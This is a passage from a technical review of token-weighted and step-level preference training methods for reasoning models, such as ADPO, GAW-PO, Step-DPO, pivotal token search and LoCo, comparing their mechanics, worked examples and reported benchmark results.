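The gains depend heavily on the threshold. On AlpacaEval, Llama's win rate was 48.2% with about 25 token types removed, 53.1% with 50 and 42.7% with 100. Dropping only the 25 most frequent types gave a worse result than DPO, even though those should be the safest to drop. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these tokens only hinder training.

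The control with random tokens is also weak. Dropping 50 random token types gave 50.2%, about the same as DPO, but those types cover so little text that the run was almost ordinary DPO. In the audit, it took about 21,000 random types on average to cover as much text as the frequent types. Saini and colleagues did not train a model with a random mask that covers that much text.

### Less entanglement or a stronger push

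ADPO changes which tokens' gradients enter the update and how strongly the pair counts. Let $k$ be the part of $\beta M$ that comes from the tokens ADPO keeps and $h$ the part from the frequent tokens. The factor that scales the pair's gradient is $\sigma(-k-h)$ in DPO and $\sigma(-k)$ in ADPO. If $k$ and $h$ are both 1, the factor is 0.12 in DPO and 0.27 in ADPO, so the gradient on the remaining tokens is 2.3 times as large in ADPO.

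This stronger push reduces dilution and could improve a model even if entanglement stayed the same. Lowering $\beta$ also makes the push fade later. Saini and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and chose the lowest for DPO, so an even lower value might have improved DPO further.

Saini and colleagues point out that ADPO both drops the frequent tokens' gradients and replaces DPO's factor $\sigma(-k-h)$ with $\sigma(-k)$. Testing each change without the other would separate the explanations, but they report neither run, so reduced entanglement is only one possible cause of ADPO's gains.

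### Weights from gradients

GAW-PO estimates which dispreferred tokens would take the preferred answer down with them. It computes all the weights before training:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters, about 160 million, to the fine-tuned model. They serve only to measure gradients, because computing every token's gradient over all seven billion parameters would cost too much.
2. For each preferred answer, add up the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities, dividing each by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Without this division, tokens that the model already predicts well would hardly count.
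3. Average the resulting directions over the whole dataset.
4. For each dispreferred token, take the inner product of its gradient with the direction from its own pair and with the dataset average. The larger of the two is its score $s_t$.
5. Divide each score by the largest absolute score in that answer, and set the weight to $w_t=\sigma(-s_t/\max|s|)$.
6. Train the full model with DPO, using these weights for the dispreferred tokens and a weight of 1 for every preferred token.

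Scores of 4, 0 and −2 give weights of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. The formula keeps all weights between 0.27 and 0.73, so the most harmful token in an answer has at most 2.7 times the weight of the best-protected one.

In the two-word example, with suffix probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and using only the pair's own direction, GAW-PO gives the dispreferred deciding token a weight of 0.73 and each dispreferred suffix token a weight of 0.35. Each preferred suffix token then loses about 0.0013 instead of 0.04, and it takes about 690 of them to cancel the gain at the deciding word, compared with 25 under DPO. If every dispreferred token had a weight of 0.489, it would take about 80 preferred suffix tokens.

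Dutulescu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. The table shows the scores in percent. The "uniform" runs gave every dispreferred token the average GAW-PO weight, 0.489, and the "random" runs drew each weight between 0 and 1.

| Benchmark | DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | GAW-PO, $\beta=0.1$ | GAW-PO, $\beta=0.002$ | Uniform, $\beta=0.002$ | Random, $\beta=0.002$ |
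|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| MATH | 68.7 | 70.4 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| Omega 500 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| AGI Eval | 60.3 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 65.1 | 64.3 |
| BBH | 45.5 | 49.8 | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 71.6 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.4 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 26.2 |
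| MBPP+ | 56.7 | 57.7 | 59.1 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 29.8 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| MMLU | 66.9 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| Average | 41.0 | 42.0 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

GAW-PO's one-point lead at $\beta=0.1$ may come from its learning rate, which was five times DPO's. When both methods used the higher rate, they performed similarly at larger values of $\beta$.

DPO and GAW-PO differed greatly at small values of $\beta$. DPO did best at around $\beta=0.02$, and at 0.002 the model it trained lost almost all its ability. GAW-PO did best at 0.002, where it beat DPO's best result. With $\beta=0.002$, the sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient is still 0.27 at a margin of 500, so DPO keeps lowering the probability of the dispreferred answers long after it has separated them from the preferred ones.

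The uniform runs show that most of the protection comes from roughly halving the penalty on dispreferred answers. This is the same as DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.489 and needs no gradient measurements. Choosing the weights by gradient added 2.1 points to the average, over half of it from HumanEval+, a coding test. Gradient-based weights had no clear advantage on the four mathematics benchmarks (the first four in the table). Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, though later runs can reuse them.

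### A wrong number that is right elsewhere

Suppose the problem is to find how many pens there are in 2 boxes of 6. The preferred answer is "2 × 6 = 12" and the dispreferred one is "2 × 2 = 4". The mistake in the dispreferred answer is the second 2, but the preferred answer also contains a 2, in the correct place. Dutulescu and colleagues use a similar case to criticize AAO.

AAO finds an exact match for the wrong 2 and gives it no weight. It also drops the multiplication and equals signs. Only the 4 remains in the dispreferred answer, and it is the correct product of 2 and 2, so any penalty falls on correct arithmetic.

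ADPO may have trouble here too. In the audit, the list of frequent types for Llama 3 includes the digits 1 to 4 and the equals sign. With that mask, training would raise the 6 in the preferred answer without directly lowering the wrong 2. (The summary of the mask used in the training runs names no digits.)

GAW-PO can give the two 2s different weights. The first has the same context in both answers, so its gradient matches that of its copy in the preferred answer, which lowers its weight. The second competes with the 6 in the same context, which tends to raise its weight. The 4 has almost no gradient because the model assigns it a probability near 1 after "2 × 2 =". In one of the paper's examples, the word "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. SparsePO's weights also depend on context, but its network learns only from the loss and may not pick out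 the mistake.

### Small words that change the meaning

Suppose the preferred answer is "You need a passport or a visa" and the dispreferred one has "and" instead of "or". The audit's list for Llama 3 includes "or", "and" and "a", so ADPO's mask removes the two words that decide the preference. The shared opening cancels, which leaves only "visa" in the loss. That word is part of the shared suffix and can work against the preferred answer. AAO does much better here because it drops "visa" and keeps "or" and "and", unless their embeddings are too similar.

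The result reverses when the answers differ by a negation. The word "not" is absent from the audit's lists for all three tokenizers, so ADPO would keep it. But if the preferred answer is "It is safe" and the dispreferred one is "It is not safe", every word in the preferred answer also appears in the other, so AAO gives them all zero weight. It only pushes "not" down and does nothing to raise "safe" in its place. One-sided pushes like this cause the squeezing effect. GAW-PO avoids this because preferred tokens always keep a weight of 1.

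### Groups of sampled answers

The same problem arises in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method for training models to reason. For each question, the model writes several answers and a checker marks each one right or wrong. If a fraction $p$ of the answers are right, every token in a right answer gets the weight $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and every token in a wrong answer gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With two right answers out of eight, the weights are 1.73 and −0.58.

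These weights add up to zero over the group, so an opening that all eight answers share cancels, as in DPO. If only $n$ of the answers share an opening, and a fraction $q$ of those are right, its net weight is

$$\frac{n\,(q-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

If the loss gives all tokens in the group the same length factor, GRPO makes an opening more likely when the answers that begin with it succeed more often than the group as a whole. This is reasonable, although luck can affect the result in such a small sample. The problem arises with correct steps that recur in different contexts. A wrong answer may contain ten good steps and one bad one, and GRPO penalizes all eleven equally.

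Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the effect on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each mathematics question, they started from the original model, took one GRPO step and checked how the log-probabilities of the correct answers had changed. For many questions, these log-probabilities rose only slightly, and for some they fell. They call this "lazy likelihood displacement". The questions with the smallest changes tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or that were right but in the wrong format.

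Removing the penalty on wrong answers often made the gains several times larger. But a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained without the penalty averaged 39.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. Models can therefore learn something useful from wrong answers, and Deng and colleagues weaken the penalty only on selected tokens.

Their method, NTHR (negative token hidden reward), scores each token of a wrong answer by

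$$\sum_{i,k}\alpha\,(h_{i,k}\cdot h'),$$

where $h'$ is the token's hidden state, $h_{i,k}$ is the hidden state for the $k$-th token of the $i$-th right answer, and $\alpha$ is the same bracketed factor as in the earlier last-layer formula. The score is therefore the inner product between the token's last-layer gradient and the gradients of all the right answers. It resembles GAW-PO's score but needs no extra passes through the model.

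For each right answer, NTHR averages how strongly its tokens support the group of right answers. The lowest of these averages is the threshold. NTHR multiplies the penalty on wrong-answer tokens that score above the threshold by $2\,|0.5-p|$, where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are right. With two right answers out of eight, the penalty is halved, and with four it is zero.

In one example, the question is how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but leaves out 29 when combining the lists, so it counts eight instead of nine. The tokens with high scores include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which any good solution would also use.

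In the one-step test, NTHR raised the right answers' log-probabilities more than sparing the same number of random tokens did. This confirms that the last-layer formula is a good approximation, but the result was expected, because NTHR selects tokens by their estimated effect on those log-probabilities. The derivation assumes that all the answers have different first tokens, so it does not cover answers with shared openings.

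*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call search tools. It finds that the harm is worse when right and wrong answers have similar hidden states, and also when the model considers the wrong answers unlikely. Unlikely tokens have larger prediction errors, so their penalties have more influence on the right answers.

Full training runs with NTHR gave modest improvements, shown here as averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

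| Model | GRPO | NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.9% | 36.3% |

For Qwen2.5-Math, weakening the penalty on every token in wrong answers gave 40.0%, less than ordinary GRPO, so the choice of tokens seems to matter. But some of these benchmarks are very small. The 3B model's average rose because its score on AMC, a set of competition problems, went from 35.0% to 47.5%. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the set has 40 problems and the model solved five more. On the much larger MATH500, its score fell from 66.6% to 65.6%.

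## Training from the step where answers diverge

Token weighting is meant to avoid penalizing the correct parts of a wrong answer in an existing pair. Developers can instead build pairs in which the wrong answer contains little correct text to protect. Both answers continue the same correct partial solution, so the pair begins at the diverging step, which is the first reasoning step or single token where the better and worse answers differ.

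### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built such pairs for mathematics in three stages:

1. The model solves problems with known answers in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
2. GPT-4 or a person reads each of these solutions until the first wrong step.
3. The model continues several times from the steps before the error. From a continuation that reaches the right answer, the researchers take the first new step as the preferred one.

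The prompt is the problem plus the correct steps before the error. The preferred answer is the new step, and the rejected answer is the wrong one. Any text after either step is discarded. The judge only has to find errors, not write corrections. A wrong step can still lead to a right answer by luck, so GPT-4 or a person may also check the preferred step.

When two answers diverge before the wrong one makes its error, rejecting the whole wrong answer also rejects some correct steps, as Lai and colleagues argue. Any opening text that the answers share is unaffected, because its terms cancel in the DPO loss, so moving it into the prompt changes nothing. But developers usually pair a wrong solution with a correct one that the model sampled independently. The two soon differ in wording, and from then on DPO pushes down the probability of every step in the wrong solution, including the correct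 ones.

Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps of 40 tokens each and makes its mistake in step seven. If the preferred solution was sampled independently, DPO lowers the probability of nearly all 400 tokens, of which 240 come before the mistake. Step-DPO lowers the probability of only the 40 tokens in step seven. It doesn't penalize the six correct steps, because the preferred step continues from them, or steps eight to ten, because they are no longer in the pair. Those last three steps may be valid reasoning from a wrong number.

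The dataset has about 10,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Lai and colleagues fine-tuned the first four models themselves.

| Model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 54.9 | 56.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
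| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 64.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |

In a comparison with 5,000 training pairs, ordinary DPO raised the MATH score of Qwen2 7B by 0.2 points and Step-DPO raised it by 1.0. For Qwen2 72B, the gains were 0.8 and 2.4. The 1.6-point difference between the methods on the 72B model equals 80 of the 5,000 test problems, so it is probably real, but the comparison doesn't show which of the two changes produced it. Doubling the training pairs to 10,000 left the 7B model's score at 55.8%.

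Lai and colleagues also tried using GPT-4's corrections as the preferred steps. Qwen2 7B scored 55.1% with these and 55.8% with steps it had generated itself. They attribute the gap to GPT-4's steps being much less probable under the model, and so harder for it to learn. A difference in style could also explain the gap. If every preferred step is in GPT-4's style and every rejected one is in the model's own, the model can widen the margin by learning the style, much as Huang and Goyal's model picked up emojis and bold text. The gap is only 0.7 points on one model, which is weak evidence that self-generated steps are better in general.

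### Errors made on purpose

Step-Controlled DPO creates errors rather than looking for them, so it needs no judge. Lu and colleagues cut a correct solution at a random step and let the model continue from there at a raised temperature. The temperature divides the token scores before the softmax, so a higher value makes unlikely tokens more common. Constant high temperatures produced garbled text, so they start at 1.1 and add 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. They repeat this until a continuation reaches a wrong answer. That continuation becomes the dispreferred answer, and the rest of the original solution is the preferred one.

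These pairs keep everything after the cut, so training on them tests Step-DPO's first change without its second. Lu and colleagues trained on a mix of these pairs and ordinary pairs of independent solutions, then compared the result with DPO on about as many ordinary pairs. The next table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Gain over equal-sized DPO, GSM8K | Gain over equal-sized DPO, MATH |
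|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned by Lu and colleagues | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral 7B | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | +0.3 | +0.6 |

All eight differences are positive, so sharing the prefix probably helps even with the later steps left in. But some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.3 points on GSM8K, which is four problems. MathCoder's large gains are also partly due to a weak control, because DPO with the larger set of ordinary pairs did worse than DPO with the smaller set. Compared with DPO on the smaller set, the gains were 1.2 and 0.4 points.

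A continuation may contain several correct steps after the cut before it goes wrong, and DPO penalizes those steps too if their wording differs from the original's. High temperatures also make the dispreferred text unlikely from the start, and lowering the probability of unlikely text causes the squeezing effect. Lu and colleagues found the method not very effective for solutions written purely as code.

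### Scoring every step

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Step-DPO* that Step-DPO ignores most of a solution and depends on GPT-4 or people to find errors. They trained a reward model to score each step between 0 and 1, then used the scores as weights in the loss. For each problem, they sampled 32 solutions and paired the four highest-scoring correct ones with the four lowest-scoring wrong ones.

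In a preferred answer, a step with score $r_i$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}},$$

and in a dispreferred answer the sign of $\gamma$ is reversed, so that low-scoring steps get the larger weights. The experiments used $\gamma=0.5$. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, no step can have more than $e^{0.5}=1.65$ times the weight of another in the same answer. In a wrong ten-step solution with six steps scoring 0.9 and four scoring 0.2, each good step has a weight of 0.086 and each bad one 0.122. So the method still pushes the good steps down, only about 30% less than the bad ones.

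A bigger change is that the weights in each answer add up to one. Xu and colleagues say that the method turns into DPO as $\gamma$ approaches zero, but each step's weight then becomes one divided by the number of steps, instead of one as in DPO. This normalizes for length in steps instead of tokens. When the wrong solution has more steps, each of them counts for less, which protects the preferred answer whether or not the method finds the errors.

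The reward model's training labels are crude. Every step of a solution gets the label 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so correct steps before an error count as bad. Step-level methods are meant to remove this fault. Using 32 solutions per problem limits the damage, because a step that occurs in both right and wrong solutions gets a middling score. Collecting this data took 8.5 hours on an A100 GPU. Labeling each step more carefully, by sampling continuations from it, took far more GPU time and changed the reward model's accuracy in judging finished solutions by only about one point.

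| Model, accuracy on MATH | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

The DPO column is an unreliable baseline. It shows Qwen2 collapsing to 20%, but Lai and colleagues trained the same model with DPO and saw a small gain. For MetaMath-Mistral, Lu and colleagues' ordinary DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.7% to 81.4%, the same score Full-Step-DPO reached, while in Xu and colleagues' runs DPO lowered it to 70.7%. On that model, Xu and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$, while Lu and colleagues used $\beta=0.5$ and a fifth of the learning rate. Much of the apparent advantage of step-level training over DPO may come from comparing it with badly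 tuned DPO.

The Step-DPO column is more useful. Its gains of 1.2 points for DeepSeekMath and 1.0 for Qwen2 match those that Lai and colleagues reported for the same models. For MetaMath-Mistral and Llama 3 8B, which Lai and colleagues did not train, Xu and colleagues reused the published pairs, so the preferred steps came from some other model. On MATH, MetaMath-Mistral gained 0.7 points and Llama 3 8B lost 0.8, which fits the claim that self-generated steps work better. On GSM8K, however, these two models gained more from Step-DPO than the other two did.

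### Pivotal token search

A wrong step can still contain dozens of harmless tokens. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) reduced the pair to one token on each side with a method called pivotal token search. They developed it for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

The search uses the probability of success, which is the chance that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from a given point. One can estimate this probability by sampling many completions from that point and checking each against a known answer or, for code, a set of tests. A token is pivotal if adding it changes the probability by at least a chosen threshold.

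In the report's main illustration, GPT-4o solves a competition problem that it gets right 31% of the time. The researchers sampled 529 completions after each token to estimate the chance of success, and marked the tokens that changed it by at least 0.2. The word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, made success likely. Later the token "(a", which had a probability of 0.12, lowered the chance of success again, although this solution still turned out correct. If DPO used the full solution as a preferred answer, it would strongly raise the probability of "(a", because the gradient on an unlikely token is large. Many other unlikely tokens that made no difference to success would further dilute the gradient.

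Estimating success after every token is expensive, so the search divides the answer recursively. It compares the probability of success before and after a segment. If the change is below the threshold, the search leaves that segment alone. Otherwise it splits the segment in two and treats each part in the same way, down to single tokens. Take an eight-token answer that turns out to be correct, with a threshold of 0.2:

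| Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | After 6 | After 7 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Over the whole answer, success rises from 0.40 to 1.00, so the search splits it after token 4. The second half rises from 0.45 to 1.00, and two more splits isolate token 6, which adds 0.45. The first half rises only from 0.40 to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the search stops there and misses both token 2, which adds 0.35, and token 4, which subtracts 0.30. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search finds every pivotal token only if success rises or falls almost steadily through the answer. Their own illustration does not meet this condition, because success rises and later drops.

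They also say that the search finds only pivotal tokens. That would be true if the probabilities were exact, but estimating them by sampling adds noise. If the true probability is 0.5 both before and after a token, and each estimate uses 50 completions, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.10. About one in twenty such tokens would pass a threshold of 0.2 by chance.

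Each training pair's prompt is the question plus all tokens before the pivotal one. The accepted answer is a single token that raises the probability of success, and the rejected answer is a single token that lowers it. Both can come from completions that the search has already sampled. The researchers search only questions on which the model succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions.

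The loss on such a pair compares two tokens in the same context. The pair has no shared suffix, no difference in length, and no harmless tokens that account for part of the margin.

### Pivotal tokens against judged answers

Phi-4 went through two rounds of DPO. The first used the pivotal-token method with about 250,000 pairs, nearly all of them for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. The second used about 840,000 pairs of full answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself, most of them labeled using GPT-4o's scores for accuracy, style and detail. Abdin and colleagues also tested each round alone.

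| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal tokens only | Judged answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

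Training on pivotal tokens worked better for mathematics, and training on judged answers worked better for chat, as one would expect from the data. The 1.2-point difference on GPQA amounts to two or three questions if the test is the usual set of 198. Much more surprisingly, training on single tokens chosen only for correctness raised the chat score by almost ten points.

The largest gap, 14.3 points on DROP, arose mostly because training on judged answers lowered the score. Abdin and colleagues believe that DROP's automatic scoring understates the final model's ability. If so, the second round may have changed how the model phrases its answers more than how well it reads.

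The ablation shows that the pivotal-token data was useful, but not that single-token pairs are better than long ones. The two rounds differ in their questions, the source of their answers and how the researchers decided which answer was better. A closer test would use the first round's questions and train on pairs of whole correct and whole wrong completions, which the search has already sampled and checked.

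### A pivotal token need not be an error

In one of the report's examples, the model can solve an equation with fractions by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies, so the first token of the other method becomes the rejected answer. In another example, the accepted and rejected tokens just begin different ways of listing the information given in a physics problem.

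A judge looking for the first error would pass over all of these tokens. Conversely, pivotal token search skips an error if the model almost always corrects it afterwards. Step-DPO therefore trains the model to avoid false statements, while pivotal token search trains it to avoid situations that it handles badly. Those situations differ between models, so a bigger one might handle both methods equally well, and would then learn an arbitrary preference from the same pair.

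### Critical steps from four samples

*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole steps. Guided pivotal optimization splits a solution at line breaks and samples four continuations from each step to estimate the chance of success. The critical step is the one that raises this chance the most. The model then writes new continuations from that step, and DPO trains on pairs of one correct and one wrong continuation.

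In the algorithm as written, both answers in a pair contain the critical step, so the step cancels out of the DPO loss and the training signal comes entirely from what the model does next. The paper's theorem about preference training covers a different setup, in which the two answers contain competing versions of the step.

The next table shows some of the results for a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, averaged over three runs.

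| Benchmark | Before | DPO | DPO from the critical step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 82.4% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.8% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |

The strongest evidence that the choice of step matters comes from a control that used random steps. With PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, restarting from critical steps gave 87.9% on MATH-500. Restarting from random steps gave 79.9%, only slightly more than ordinary PPO's 79.6%.

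This worked surprisingly well, given that four samples provide little information about a step. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 throughout a solution, and the researchers estimate it with four samples at each of ten consecutive steps. In about four cases out of five, some step will appear to raise the chance by 0.5 or more through luck. Yu and colleagues found that more samples helped, up to about twelve.

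The starting score also looks low. In Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), *SteadyThought*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family scores 82.0% on MATH-500, ten points more than the seven-billion-parameter model here. The GPO tests may have cut off long answers or parsed their format incorrectly. If so, some of the improvement in every row could come from shorter or better-formatted answers.

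Yu and colleagues also asked 50 students to pick the most critical of four steps in each of five solutions. Between 44% and 88% chose the step that GPO had selected, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The other three options were random steps, so the survey shows that GPO's choices look important but doesn't test whether they are the best ones.

### Abandoned lines of thought

Reasoning models often find a promising approach, drop it, and try several others before they answer. The better continuation at such a point stays with the promising approach. In *SteadyThought*, Peng and colleagues look for these switches by searching for paragraphs that start with phrases such as "alternatively", and for paragraph breaks where the model is very uncertain about its next token both before and after the break.

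The model continues each abandoned thought while the software makes words like "wait", "but" and "however" almost impossible to generate. If this continuation reaches the right answer, it becomes the preferred one, and the original text after the switch becomes the dispreferred one. The prompt contains the question and the abandoned thought, but none of the thoughts before it.

Peng and colleagues train with a length-normalized loss based on SimPO. After training, Qwen3 8B used 34.5% fewer tokens on average across three mathematics benchmarks and one code benchmark, and its average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.2%. A comparison of losses on MATH-500 shows how much the results depended on the starting point of the pair.

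| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | Qwen3 8B accuracy | Qwen3 8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 4,385 | 91.4% | 4,724 |
| DPO, whole answers | 82.6% | 4,273 | 91.8% | 4,495 |
| DPO, from the switch | 82.8% | 4,428 | 92.8% | 4,594 |
| SimPO, whole answers | 81.6% | 4,049 | 93.6% | 2,908 |
| SteadyThought loss, from the switch | 83.6% | 2,691 | 93.4% | 2,139 |

With DPO, starting at the switch made almost no difference. This is expected because the shared prefix cancels, so both versions would have the same loss if Peng and colleagues had kept the earlier thoughts in the prompt. With length normalization, the prefix no longer cancels. Because the preferred answers here are usually much shorter, much of the training can go toward raising the probability of the shared prefix. Starting at the switch avoids this waste, and it accounts for most of the savings for the smaller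 model.

Peng and colleagues attribute DPO's weak results to the difference in length between the preferred and dispreferred answers. Tiny drops in the probabilities of thousands of dispreferred tokens can widen the margin so much that the update nearly stops before the model has learned to stay with its first idea.

### Stopping sooner

This cannot be the whole story, because another group obtained large savings with plain DPO. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Locally*, train a model to stop when it already has enough to answer. Their method, LoCo, builds each pair as follows:

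1. Measure the model's confidence in each paragraph as the average probability of its likeliest next token.
2. Flag a paragraph if its confidence is in the lowest quarter and has changed sharply from the paragraph before.
3. Ask a larger model, Qwen3-30B, whether the next paragraph only goes over settled ground again. If it makes progress or gives the answer, drop the point.
4. Sample eight continuations from the flagged point, with all earlier reasoning kept as the prompt. The shortest correct one becomes the preferred answer if it saves at least 300 tokens, and the original continuation becomes the dispreferred one.

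The researchers applied this to the same DeepSeek-R1 model that Yu and colleagues used. Its solutions became 41.7% to 45.4% shorter on mathematics and 23.4% to 36.3% shorter on code, although all the training problems were mathematical. Accuracy stayed the same or improved.

LoCo's dispreferred continuations can also run to thousands of tokens, and its $\beta$ is 0.1, so length alone does not make DPO fail here. LoCo keeps the full context the model will have when it is used, and samples its preferred answers without banning words. Either difference might matter, and so might the learning rate. Taking the shortest of eight correct continuations would favor brevity at any point in a solution, so training from random points would show how much the search for overthinking adds.

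### Wrong labels and later recovery

The quality of step-level pairs depends on how accurately the judge locates the first error in a solution. In Step-DPO, if the judge marks the error too late, the prompt already contains a mistake and few continuations will reach the right answer, so the third stage discards most of these cases. If the judge marks it too early, a correct step becomes the rejected answer. No stage filters out this pair, and the model learns to prefer one correct step over another. Sampling a few continuations from the rejected step would expose the misjudgment, because many of them would reach the right answer.

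The preferred steps seem more reliable. Lu and colleagues checked 369 steps from 87 solutions with correct answers and found errors in two. Their questions were open-ended, so a faulty argument would rarely produce the right number. Lai and colleagues took some of their problems from AQuA, a multiple-choice set where a lucky guess is much more likely, so they had reason to do an extra check of preferred steps.

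A model can also recover from a mistake. Peng and colleagues collected problems on which the model's first thought was wrong and made it continue from there. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 13.2% of cases, and Qwen3 8B in 23.5%. A method that looks for the first error gives the same label to a mistake the model would have corrected and one that ruins the solution. Estimates of success avoid this because they count the continuations that recover.

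But none of these pairs is designed to teach recovery. Step-DPO ends the rejected answer at the error, and Lu and colleagues drop correct solutions that contain words like "error" or "apologies", which are often the ones where the model noticed a mistake. In Peng and colleagues' test, models trained to persist got better at changing course. After training, the two models recovered in 20.3% and 26.6% of cases, with continuations about 30% shorter. With the other methods, training a model to persist could still make it worse at changing course.

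### The cost of finding the point

| Method | What marks the point | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | GPT-4 or a person finds the first error | several continuations per error |
| Step-Controlled DPO | a random step of a correct solution | continuations until one fails |
| Full-Step-DPO | none; a reward model scores all steps | 32 solutions per problem |
| Pivotal token search | a jump in estimated success | many completions per estimate |
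| GPO | the largest rise in estimated success | 4 continuations per step |
| SteadyThought | switching phrases or uncertainty | a continuation per thought |
| LoCo | low, unstable confidence, then a judge | 8 continuations per flagged point |

Pivotal token search requires the most computation, and recursive division makes it practical. If each split halves the segment, finding one pivotal token among 512 takes about ten estimates. At 100 completions per estimate, that is about 1,000 completions, compared with more than 51,000 for testing every token. An answer with several pivotal tokens needs more completions. For GPO, Yu and colleagues report that PPO training took about 1.9 times as long, and preparing data for methods like DPO took about 1.8 times as long.

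A method that needs less computation per pair can use more pairs for the same total. Lu and colleagues' random cuts need no estimates, and they still beat ordinary pairs in every comparison of equal size. No experiment has compared random cuts, first errors and pivotal tokens on the same model with the same amount of computation.

### Displacement on short pairs

Shorter pairs remove some causes of likelihood displacement but not all. Two versions of a step often differ in one number and then continue with the same words, so Step-DPO pairs can still share a suffix within the step. Single-token pairs have no shared suffix, but the earlier experiments with "Yes" and "No" showed that the preferred token can still lose probability.

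Whether that does harm depends on which tokens gain probability. Suppose the accepted token has a probability of 0.3 and leads to success 80% of the time, while the rejected one has 0.5 and leads to success 30% of the time. All other tokens share the remaining 0.2 and lead to success 50% of the time. If training lowers the accepted token to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.1, the others rise to 0.7, and the overall chance of success still improves from 0.49 to 0.54. But if the other tokens lead to success only 20% of the time, the same shift lowers the overall chance from 0.43 to 0.33.

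Phi-4's higher scores suggest that harmful shifts of this kind were not common in its training, but benchmark scores do not show whether the accepted tokens became more likely. Developers who use the search could check this with little extra work. The completions they sampled from the text before a pivotal token begin with many different tokens, so they can use the same data to estimate a rough success rate for each common alternative. After training, they can look up which of those alternatives gained probability.

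## Pairs made by editing one answer

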